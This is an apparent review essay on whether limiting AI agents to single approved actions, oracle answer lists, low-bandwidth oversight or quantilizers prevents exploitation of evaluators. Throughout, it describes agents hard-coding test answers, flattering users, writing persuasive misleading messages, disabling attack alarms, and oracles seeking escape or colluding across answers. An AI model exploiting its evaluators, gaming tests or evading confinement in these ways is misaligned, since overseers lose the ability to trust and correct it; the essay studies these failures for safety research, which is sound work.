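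| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without revealing that it would come from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a realistic simulation and uses the result | The agent may steer the evaluator into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation and uses the result | The agent may learn any exploit that works in the simulation |
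| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments with language models use the second kind. With a prediction market, an outcome can affect approval before it happens. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden information in a summary and predict a high reward. The evaluator would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders liked it.

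On AXRP, Filan argued that a person's own forecast can go wrong in the same way. He used an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system is writing a book. The evaluator reads the first paragraph and correctly predicts that the finished book will sell. She doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI, so she rewards the paragraph, which is the first step of a plan she would reject if she understood it.

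An evaluator who doesn't foresee that an action will lead to a high reward won't approve of it for that reason. One who foresees both the reward and the exploit behind it will reject the action. The danger is an evaluator who foresees the reward but not the exploit. Lindner thought this case was less likely than the other two, because the evaluator would have to be good at predicting results but bad at seeing how they come about.

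Filan replied with a natural example. An agent proposes handing a task to another program or to a company, and the evaluator may have good reason to believe that it will meet its target but no idea how. Lindner agreed that this kind of approval makes the reward depend on the outcome again, and said that the team has no general answer to how designers should avoid this. The gap is serious because people often trust a method because it has worked before, without understanding why it works.

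Relying on an evaluator's foresight can also make an agent less capable. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake but later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people could not have predicted its value. Filan pointed out that AlphaGo's opponent took the move seriously once he saw it, so evaluators with time to study a move might approve of some they could not have invented. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval of its moves and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur.

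Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' exploits. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people might not understand.

### Approval from a learned model

In practice, a developer would probably have to use a learned model for much of the approval, and that model could be wrong. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) made a first attempt to test this in the camera experiment. Heath started from the data the DeepMind team had released and did not fully repeat its runs. In that data, the ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

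Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other to the exploit, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent again never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

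These results provide very little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything. With more training, it might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers. Shah wrote in the comments on the blog post that the core team had moved on to other work, so other researchers may have to run any larger tests.

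### Exploits that need only one step

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address single-step exploitation. Their example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot chooses replies that match the user's beliefs over true ones. Such a reply can earn a high rating immediately, so ignoring later rewards does not remove the incentive to give it.

The programming experiment also produced a single-step exploit. Even when the tests were good, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs.

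In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues argue that replacing multi-step exploits with single-step ones is still progress. Like Christiano, they point to the smaller number of options. They also note that a single action can't lead the evaluator through a series of unfamiliar situations before it gives a score. Because designers can limit the harm an action does by choosing a suitably small step, Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step exploits to be useless more often than dangerous.

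Farquhar and colleagues argue, on what they call pragmatic grounds, that single-step exploits are easier to detect and prevent. The length penalty gives this claim some support, but it worked because a program that lists every answer is unusually long. A false message that persuades its reader need not be longer than a true one. They also let the agent explain its action before receiving approval, and they accept that this can make single-step exploitation more likely. The explanation may help the evaluator understand the action, but it also gives the agent a chance to mislead.

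A reader of the blog post asked whether MONA would produce actions that look good to the evaluator but achieve nothing. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless evaluator might approve clicking on the menu instead of the booking page, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the evaluator see the immediate result of each action before scoring it.

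As with Nadia's itinerary, watching the steps as they happen helps only if the evaluator notices the mistake, and an evaluator who believes a misleading message may not notice it.

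## The case that one rich action is enough to fool an evaluator

Turner thinks a smart agent would find such misleading messages even if it chose only one action at a time. In a second essay from 2022, he lists approval-directed agents among the designs he wants researchers to give up.

He concedes that an approval-directed agent searches over actions, and that there are exponentially fewer actions than plans. If the agent has only about ten possible actions, he expects the problem of adversarial inputs to be "pretty tame", though he would still have his other concerns with the approach. But if the possible actions include things like three-paragraph descriptions in English, he thinks that some of these will be seriously adversarial, and that a smart approval-directed agent will find and exploit them.

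Suppose Nadia's assistant has ten buttons, one for each of ten hotels in Lisbon. If she overrates the Chiado, the assistant presses that button and she gets a disappointing room. If it can instead write her a three-paragraph recommendation, it chooses every word she reads, including claims she can't check. It can then lead her into new mistakes as well as exploit the ones she already makes, which is all it could do with the buttons.

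Someone objected to Turner that his general argument proved too much. An evaluator could give 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else, and no plan would fool it. Turner agreed that an evaluator can't be fooled when its designers have just listed the few options they want. The danger comes when people want an option they could not have specified themselves, which is also the main reason to let an assistant write. Nadia could check ten hotels herself, but she may want a recommendation she would never have thought of.

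Turner also describes an error that doesn't involve persuasion. He imagines being an evaluator who has to score a single plan to help at a soup kitchen. The plan looks good, but he can't tell whether it should get 20 or 0.1. The evaluator doesn't know what score it would have given a plan for political activism, so its scores may not be on a consistent scale. An agent can then benefit from whichever plan happens to be scored too high. Nadia can avoid this with ten hotels by comparing them side by side, but she can't do that with every message her assistant could write.

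### What the objection assumes

Turner states his objection in a couple of sentences. Written out as an argument, it needs five premises:

1. The agent takes the action that it expects its evaluator to rate highest.
2. Its possible actions include several paragraphs of text.
3. Some of these texts would do serious harm, yet the evaluator would rate them above every honest action.
4. The agent is capable enough to find one of them.
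5. Nothing else in the system prevents the agent from finding or using it.

If all five claims are true, the agent will exploit its evaluator with a single action. The first two describe the design, so a designer can make them false by changing it. The other three are empirical, and Turner offers no experiment to support them.

The premise about harmful texts requires that a misleading text both fool the evaluator and score higher than every honest one. Nadia might believe a false description of the Chiado and still prefer an honest description of the Alfama, so the assistant would send the honest one. If her scale stops at 100 and an honest proposal already gets 100, a misleading one can at best tie with it. The premise is more plausible when the honest options are mediocre, or when the evaluator can always give a higher number to something that looks better.

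To find the text, the agent also has to predict how this particular evaluator would react, which requires more than general intelligence. If it predicts poorly, it may choose a harmless text that it wrongly expects her to love. Turner's argument is about capable agents, but he doesn't say how capable they would have to be.

### Arguments the evaluator would never think of

Christiano similarly worries that an agent searching for arguments in favour of an action may find some that its evaluator never would, even if the evaluator is more intelligent. Intelligence helps an evaluator judge arguments, but the evaluator may never have seen the sort that a search for high ratings turns up.

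Suppose Nadia is so careful that a misleading argument has only a one in a thousand chance of convincing her. She would rarely mislead herself with an argument she thought of. But if the assistant tries 5,000 such arguments on an accurate model of her, and each has an independent chance of working, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

One reader asked Christiano why an evaluator couldn't just consider how much it would approve of an action if it had come up with the idea itself. Christiano replied that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search, and he finds such searches scary for the same reason. An evaluator reading an agent's proposal may not have that understanding, however good the proposal looks.

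His example is an AI system that protects its user from attack. The user gives it a high reward whenever no attack seems to have happened. The system searches for actions that will lead the user to believe there was no attack, and one of them is to disable whatever would have revealed one. The reader objected that the evaluator in *Approval directed agents* is not supposed to work like this, because it approves only of actions whose good consequences it can anticipate itself.

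Christiano answered that an evaluator can't always limit itself in this way without making the agent less useful. In an interview, he gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument people can't understand. If people refuse whatever they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. If they approve the design because similar proposals have worked before, the system may have information about this one that they lack. Christiano thinks evaluators have to rely on past results in this way, so the risk can arise even if they approve a proposal before seeing its outcome.

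The reader pointed out that people can mislead themselves in the same way. Someone with an unreliable detector of network attacks might try several defences and keep the one that happened to stop the alarm. That seems right, and it shows that selecting whatever produces a good reading is enough to exploit an evaluator, even without any intention to deceive.

The informed oversight problem is how to give an evaluator enough information to judge an agent's action. Even if the agent can explain its action, Christiano doubts that rewarding it for convincing the evaluator gives it the right incentive. A short article on the problem, *informed oversight*, considers showing the evaluator the agent's thought processes along with the action. The evaluator could then use all the agent's information, but only if it understood something about how the agent thinks.

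Access to the agent's training data might not be enough either. As training improves its actions, the agent may learn patterns that help it predict what will happen. Christiano sees no guarantee that an evaluator who studies the same data will learn all of them. This problem can arise without a long plan, because a single action can rely on one fact that the agent has learned and the evaluator hasn't.

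### When approval requires a forecast

In 2020, Richard Ngo, who invented the AI novelist example that Filan used on AXRP, made a different criticism of training that scores each action by approval and ignores later rewards, as MONA does. He argued that this makes training much harder, because the evaluator has to predict what an action will lead to, and that nobody had shown a clear gain in safety.

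Suppose the assistant emails Nadia's host to ask for a later start. Ordinary reinforcement learning can give the email a score of zero, then give a high or low reward when the host replies and pass the credit back to the email. With approval-based training, someone has to judge the email before the reply arrives. Ngo thinks training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades, because its developers would first have had to understand the advantages of its moves.

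He also argued that ignoring later rewards doesn't make an agent safer by itself. For any way of approving actions, there is a reward that leads to the same best behaviour when training does count later rewards. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the approval for action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the state that follows, this reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the highest approval available in *s*′)

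As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. We can apply the formula to the earlier example, in which flattery lowered the assistant's rating today but raised tomorrow's. Suppose γ is 1, so later rewards count in full, and the task ends tomorrow, so there is nothing to subtract from tomorrow's rating.

| Today's summary | Rating today | Best rating tomorrow | Ngo's reward today | Reward tomorrow | Total |
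|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Flattering | 60 | 90 | −30 | 90 | 60 |

Ngo's formula subtracts tomorrow's rating from today's reward, which cancels any benefit from flattery. The total reward over both days equals today's rating, so even an agent that plans for both days sends the honest summary.

As with MONA, approval that perfectly tracks a flawed reward can teach an agent to exploit the flaw, so whether approval is safer depends on how the evaluator decides what to approve.

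But the equivalence doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe in practice. Turner, who defended approval in this discussion, pointed out that even approvals assigned at random correspond to some reward, and nobody would expect them to produce an agent that seeks power. Rohin Shah, who later helped write the blog post on MONA, asked why anyone would make the conversion. With approval, the agent can already see which action is good, but with the converted reward it has to work this out again. The conversion also requires finding the highest approval available in the next state, which is easy among three hotels but not among all possible messages.

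Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its training. If the agent can raise its own scores at some later step, training that counts later rewards gives it a reason to reach that step, while training on single actions gives it no systematic reason to do so. Ngo gave this little weight because he thought an agent would be very unlikely to discover such tampering by chance.

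The disagreement between Ngo and Shah was mostly about what people do when they approve of something. Shah mainly argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe worthwhile, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. His example was an AI system that steered its boat in circles in a racing game because this earned a high score. A person rating each action would not have approved of going in circles.

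Ngo gave the example of an agent that is rewarded for each berry it collects. The agent has a reason to gain power, because power helps it collect more berries. Ngo argued that the agent would have the same incentive if an evaluator approved of actions according to how many berries they will bring. Shah replied that an evaluator who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that anyone able to notice the attempt could also penalise it through the reward.

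Shah thought people can judge an action without adding up its consequences. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by forecasting outcomes. An evaluator that judged this way could reject a takeover no matter how many berries it would yield. Shah agreed that an evaluator training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to judge by consequences, but he expected the evaluator to be more intelligent than the agent.

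Rules like this also require the evaluator to recognise what an action does. Nadia can easily reject a message that asks for her email password and says the assistant will use it to take over her account. She would find it harder to reject one that claims the assistant needs the password because the airline has sent an urgent notice to an old address. Shah's defence works well when it is obvious what an action does, but Turner's objection is about text written to make a harmful action look acceptable.

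### Reading the propaganda in advance

Ngo's novelist example shows how approval for a single action can go wrong even if no single action is persuasive enough to mislead anyone. An AI system is trying to write a bestseller one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda. Filan's evaluator failed to foresee the propaganda, but the evaluator in Ngo's original version does look ahead. To judge the first paragraph, she predicts the rest of the book in enough detail to read the propaganda, and it persuades her. She then scores the first paragraph slightly higher, which reinforces the system's tendency to make such plans.

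The evaluator could try to predict that propaganda is coming without imagining it in detail. Ngo replied that she would still have to know whether the propaganda would help make the book a bestseller, which means analysing it closely enough to understand its effects. He thinks that if she can't forecast in that much detail, she also can't train the system to do difficult work. To train a system to build a rocket, for example, she would have to approve of particular nuts and bolts months before they became useful. Ngo thinks engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so a forecast good enough for the rocket would probably be good enough to recreate the propaganda.

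This last step is a guess. An evaluator who learns from a forecast that a book will argue for giving AI more power might be much less moved than someone who reads the book. She might also approve of the bolts because an engineer she trusts has explained their purpose, without predicting every later step herself. But Ngo's example shows that asking an evaluator to look further ahead can expose her to more of what the agent intends to write, so foresight does not automatically protect her.

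The researcher Evan Hubinger raised one possible exception. If training rewards a system only for matching what the evaluator would have done, the evaluator never judges the consequences of the system's actions, so manipulating her forecast earns the system no reward. Ngo thought this was a reasonable point but didn't expect such a system to compete with other machine learning methods.

### How good the evaluator has to be

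In 2022, Shah disagreed with Turner's essay, replying that an evaluator only has to be robust enough that the agent it is evaluating can't exploit its errors. It does not have to be right about everything. If Nadia's assistant can't find any of the messages that would fool her, her weakness does her no harm.

Turner answered that a single serious mistake is almost always enough to ruin the result in the limit, because the number of plans the agent can search grows exponentially with their length. He thinks people should instead give an agent values of its own, as in his example of the child who wants to work hard rather than get high ratings for it.

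Shah argued that this approach has the same kind of problem. Suppose people want to train an agent to value diamonds. If they accidentally reward it for a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, it may come to value the pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. In either case, the agent would pursue the wrong value as hard as another agent might pursue a high score.

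Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. On his account, a value is a set of influences on a person's decisions. Someone who likes sweets may salivate on hearing the word "candy", buy some when hungry and keep a supply at home. If one of these habits disappears, the person still likes sweets. Shah agreed that losing one piece of a value need not destroy it, but worried that training might create a different value in the first place.

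Turner also argued that an agent with its own values has a reason to avoid fooling itself, while an agent that wants high ratings does not. He accepted that an agent with its own values can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested that the hard-working child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, and die. Turner agreed that something like this could happen, but said the child would not be looking for a plan that misled him.

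Shah doubted that the difference was so clear. An agent that values diamonds might consider a cheaper way of making them that leaves some impurities. It would have to decide whether the result still counted as diamond, and the saving would give it a reason to say yes. Another participant argued that an agent seeking approval needs both the intended motive and a robust evaluator, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right motive. Shah answered that both difficulties come from people's inability to judge an agent's plans accurately, including the plans they reward in training. The participant still favoured giving agents their own values, but agreed that this was not obviously the better approach.

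This part of the exchange is about motivation in general, so it doesn't settle whether limiting an agent to single actions helps. An agent that values diamonds could choose whole plans, and an agent that wants approval could choose single actions.

Shah's point about sufficient robustness bears on that choice, because an evaluator who faces ten possible actions only has to judge those ten well enough. Turner considers the problem tame in that case. His answer relies on the exponential number of plans, so it doesn't by itself show that an evaluator will fail on single actions. For messages, he must also show that a capable agent can find a harmful message that this evaluator would rate above the honest alternatives.

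A short list of finished proposals is not necessarily safe, though. Turner had suggested that realistic agents avoid the worst of the problem because they consider only a few plans. Shah replied that the number of plans makes no difference by itself, because how the agent came up with them also matters. If Nadia's assistant has discarded thousands of drafts to find the three most likely to impress her, showing her only those three does not make them any less misleading.

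Shah would make the evaluator harder to fool by giving it more information. Someone who sees only an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, to use his example, may not be able to tell what it is for. Shah wants the evaluator to see all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the agent's entire training history. He would also expect a good evaluator to reject any plan that made the agent much more intelligent without a matching improvement in the evaluator. An evaluator that today's agent can't exploit may be easy for a more capable agent to fool, even if the possible actions stay the same.

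## The case for limiting what the evaluator reads and how hard the agent searches

Shah wants the evaluator to see more, but other researchers would show it less because everything an agent writes for its evaluator is a chance to mislead it. From this point of view, the number of steps is the wrong thing to limit. Pressing a hotel button and writing a three-paragraph recommendation each count as one action, but the recommendation is riskier because it gives Nadia's assistant many more choices. Designers could restrict those choices directly, or they could let the assistant write freely and limit how hard it searches for text that will get a high rating.

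### How much an answer can carry

Choosing between two options takes one bit of information, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. If Nadia writes down 16 hotels and her assistant picks one, its answer carries 4 bits, because 2⁴ is 16. Free text carries far more. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), estimates that ten words of typical English allow about 10⁸ possibilities, or roughly 2.6 bits a word.

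| What the assistant can send | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 listed hotels | 16 | 4 |
| Ten words of ordinary English | about 10⁸ | about 27 |
| A hundred words of ordinary English | about 10⁷⁸ | about 260 |

At a minute each, Nadia could check all 16 hotels in about a quarter of an hour. Nobody could check 10⁷⁸ paragraphs.

The bits measure how much the assistant chooses, which can differ from how much Nadia reads. If her sister has written a page about each of the 16 hotels, the assistant still sends only 4 bits by picking one for Nadia to read. But if the assistant wrote the pages itself, 4 bits badly understates its influence. This is Shah's objection to relying on a short list.

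### An oracle that picks from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its confinement, and could give at least one answer that would eventually get it released.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. It would still prefer to send the message that leads to its release, but that message isn't on the list. In the simplest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

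People check the list of allowed answers before the oracle picks one, so its persuasiveness can't affect the check. A more capable oracle can't add answers to the list, but it may find a harmful use for one that looked innocent to the checkers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where the oracle can make an answer come true by giving it. For example, if investors buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle can earn a reward for a good prediction without predicting anything.

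People also have to know enough to write the list. In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong acknowledges that users of these designs can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. He thinks the designs can still do a surprising amount of useful work. For example, funders might not know which of a million research projects is best. The oracle names one, which takes only 20 bits, and they fund it and another chosen at random. A year later, they reward the oracle if they judge that its choice did better.

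This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to define success in advance. But the oracle's reward depends on what the funders think a year later, so it has a reason to pick the team best at impressing them. One commenter on Armstrong's contest described a worse case, in which a hostile AI system is about to appear and would give the oracle the highest possible reward if it took over. If one of the listed actions would stop that system, the oracle will recommend a different one. The list prevents the oracle from talking people into something they never considered, but the oracle can still choose the worst option on it.

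Armstrong and O'Rourke also say it is crucial that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. MONA applies the same restriction in training, so limiting the number of bits doesn't remove the need to limit how far ahead the agent looks.

Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't verify the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when people read it. This opportunity disappears if people can check and reward the first half separately, and shut down the first oracle before starting the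 second.

### Evaluators that read very little

Christiano arrived at a similar limit while working on iterated amplification, his plan for making evaluators more capable than any one person. A group of people with AI assistants answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Developers then train an AI system to do what the group does and use copies of that system to form a more capable group.

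A text that turns one member against the others could ruin the whole group. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano calls such a text an attack and gives the example of a clever argument for sabotaging the collaboration. Adding more readers doesn't help if they all have the same weakness, because an argument that fools one person will also fool ten copies of that person.

Christiano proposes splitting questions into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. Members of a group pass the pieces around and combine the answers, but no one reads the whole question. Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight. A low-bandwidth evaluator accepts only inputs from a finite set, so people could in principle record and check its response to every input beforehand. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person spends between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever seems relevant.

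Christiano roughly estimates how much testing is feasible. Someone who tries a new question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 in a year, and ten people get through two million. He suspects that people looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as people trying questions at random. Testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions therefore seems easy to him. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10³⁰ not containing one, but he doesn't know where between those numbers it becomes unsafe.

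Saunders estimates that 10³⁰ possibilities correspond to only 38 words of ordinary English. Christiano's uncertain range therefore ends well short of the three-paragraph messages that worry Turner. But these numbers are intuitions, and random testing can miss rare attacks. An attack that comes up once in 100 million random questions has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 million tests.

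The obvious drawback is that an evaluator who sees only small pieces may not be able to judge the whole. Christiano gives an example from another researcher, Wei Dai. A translator can put a French sentence into English without being able to explain how. If nobody in the group is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the task is split finely enough, the group may know no French and can only suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepts that such an "impoverished overseer" loses some abilities. He hopes the group can make up for this by consulting outside experts, although it would have to weigh the benefits of their help against the risks.

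Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the same difficulty affects a much more important ability, that of understanding what it means for an AI system to help its user and leave the user in control. Christiano's approach depends on people's sense of this. If the system learns it from people who read large amounts of text, the text may corrupt them, but if they read only small amounts, they will lack some of the information they need. Dai thinks consulting outside experts doesn't help, because they have to read something too.

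Some judgements seem impossible to split into parts. Christiano played a game in which two people argued about what an image showed, breaking their claims into simpler ones until a judge could settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's essay pointed out that this works for cats and dogs, where people can say what the differences are. People can also tell apart two very similar faces without being able to say how. Manipulation may be similar. Nadia might sense from the tone of a whole message that someone is trying to sell her something, even if each sentence looks fine by itself.

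Some commenters considered a compromise in which evaluators who read freely would work out the rules for low-bandwidth evaluators, and people would then check those rules. Saunders's readers noticed that an attack that corrupted the first group could end up in the rules and corrupt whoever checked them. One answer was that a smaller group might produce the rules before an attack became likely. For instance, a process with 10¹⁵ parts might be safe even if one with 10²⁰ parts would probably fail.

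Keeping each evaluator safe doesn't guarantee that the group behaves well, either. In Christiano's example, one member answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour would best satisfy that answer. Both questions are harmless separately, but together they make the system pursue its own, possibly mistaken, idea of what the user wants. Christiano has since conceded that this way of splitting up questions can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

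### Drawing from the top instead of taking the best

The other kind of limit restricts how hard the agent searches, without shortening the message. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which tries to choose a good action without searching for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design and its main results.

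A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, a set of possible actions and their probabilities, which might describe what a careful person would do. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one of those actions at random. With *q* = 0.1 it draws from the top 10 per cent, and with *q* = 1 it imitates the person.

This puts a limit on how much harm it can do. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never less than zero. Then

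*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q* for every action *a*, so

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*)

The first line holds because the quantilizer discards every action below the cut-off and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1. The second line multiplies both sides by the harm and sums over all actions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

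Nadia has a trustworthy travel agent, and one in 10,000 of the messages he might write to her would be manipulative. If her assistant picks at random from the highest-rated tenth of those messages, she has at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting a manipulative one. If it picks from the highest-rated hundredth, the chance is at most one in 100. If the highest-rated message is manipulative, an assistant that always sends that message will manipulate her every time.

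This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the message, so the bound applies to three paragraphs as well as to ten buttons, and nobody has to read the possible messages in advance. It holds even if Nadia is easy to fool, because at worst she rates all the manipulative messages above the rest. A similar limit applies to picking the best of 16 drafts from the travel agent, since this can't make any message more than 16 times as likely.

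A quantilizer also never does anything that the trusted source would never do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that agents can lose this protection if they choose the action with the best weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human behaviour. A high enough score can outweigh the lack of resemblance. MIRI makes a related argument that an agent that aims only for a good enough result might build another agent that maximises the score, whereas a quantilizer probably won't if the trusted source would be very unlikely to do so.

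The number of steps does matter if the agent draws again at each step. Suppose an exploit needs three particular messages, and the assistant draws each one from the top tenth of its options. Each message can become up to 10 times as likely, and these increases multiply, so the whole sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. If the assistant instead drew once from the top tenth of complete three-message plans, the sequence could become at most 10 times as likely. For a quantilizer with a fixed *q*, choosing single actions can therefore give a weaker guarantee than choosing a whole plan. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

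### When the bound helps

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy when the designers know nothing about hidden harm except that the trusted distribution does little of it on average. *When to use quantilization* explains why. The designers can protect themselves by limiting how much more likely any action may become than it is under the trusted distribution. Within that limit, the agent gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions as likely as allowed and never choosing the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

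The guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey shows that it fails if the score can also leave out unlimited benefits. Suppose half of the travel agent's messages save Nadia trouble worth 10 points, the other half cause her trouble worth 10 points, and her ratings reflect neither effect. The hidden effect averages zero, so the travel agent looks safe. But if the harmful half gets higher ratings, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 sends only those messages, and she loses 10 points every time. Larger hidden effects would increase the loss without limit, and only imitation is guaranteed to do as well as the travel agent.

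Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. In each game, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. In another, the agent earned points indefinitely by trapping a pinball between two bumpers.

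In all three games, the quantilizers did better at the intended task than the agents that maximised the score. They clearly did better than imitating the players only in the hopping game, and only with *q* = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the results don't follow it very closely. Carey points out that the trained agents only approximated quantilizers and learned from a limited sample of human play. None of the games involved an agent writing to an evaluator, which is the case that matters most for Turner's objection.

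### Finding a distribution to trust

For messages, the hardest part is probably finding the trusted distribution. If 2 per cent of the travel agent's messages are manipulative and *q* is 0.01, the bound allows every message in the top hundredth to be manipulative. This could easily happen, since the manipulation itself may raise a message's rating. The bound is useful only when the harmful share of the distribution is much smaller than *q*.

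*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the source, by asking it to continue a text in which a good person describes how they would do a task. The model may instead produce the words of someone who isn't so good but believes they are. Using a single draw is fairly safe if the source is good, but it gives up the advantage of selecting. Drawing more often and keeping the best result makes the agent more capable and less safe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the incentive to exploit the supervising models as high under reinforcement learning with a learned reward model and low under imitation, which fits this trade-off.

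It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called this an open problem. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests approximating a quantilizer by rewarding the agent for a high score and penalising it according to how much more likely it makes any action than the trusted distribution does. In practice, developers would estimate the penalty from a sample of the agent's actions, which could easily miss a harmful message that the agent made a million times more likely but still sent very rarely.

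## Whether fewer options means smaller errors

Arithmetic with round numbers shows how far Christiano's argument about fewer options goes. Figures without a named source are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

### Counting the options

Suppose an agent presses one of ten buttons at each of 50 steps. If it chooses one press at a time, it compares ten options per step, or 500 in all, whereas if it chooses a whole plan, it has 10⁵⁰ options. A computer checking a billion billion plans per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to check them all.

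Now suppose the action is a message. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 300 tokens is a little over 200 words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴¹⁰, possible strings of that length.

Most of these strings are gibberish that Nadia would immediately score low, so a fairer count includes only plausible text. If ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point, there are 10³⁰⁰ messages. Saunders's lower estimate of 2.6 bits a word gives about 10¹⁷⁶ messages of 225 words. Even by his estimate, there are as many possible messages of about 64 words as there are 50-step plans of button presses.

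Choosing one message at a time reduces the number of options from 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, for 50 messages planned together, to 10³⁰⁰ for each message. But this helps little if those 10³⁰⁰ options already include one that exploits an error in the evaluator.

### How the largest error grows

The number of options matters only through its effect on the evaluator's errors. Suppose each score has an error that follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero and a typical size, or standard deviation, of σ. Among *N* options, the largest error is on average at most

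σ √(2 ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard argument for bounds of this kind. For any positive number *t*, the quantity e^(*t* × largest error) is no greater than the sum of e^(*t* × error) over all the options. With normal errors, that sum averages *N* e^(*t*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2, and the value of *t* that makes this smallest gives the formula.

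| What the agent chooses | Number of options | Largest error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten buttons | 10 | 2.1σ |
| A plan of 50 button presses | 10⁵⁰ | 15σ |
| A plausible 300-token message | 10³⁰⁰ | 37σ |
| Any 300-token string | 10¹⁴¹⁰ | 81σ |

The bound is loose for small numbers of options (the largest of ten independent errors actually averages 1.54σ) and close for large ones. It grows very slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of options to the fourth power. Going from ten options to 10,000 doubles the bound, and doubling it again takes 10¹⁶ options.

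If Nadia's scores are typically off by 3 points, the bound is about 6 points for the buttons and 46 for the plans. It is 112 points for plausible messages, which is more than her whole scale. Errors can't follow a bell curve that far out, so the larger figures show only that more options allow larger errors.

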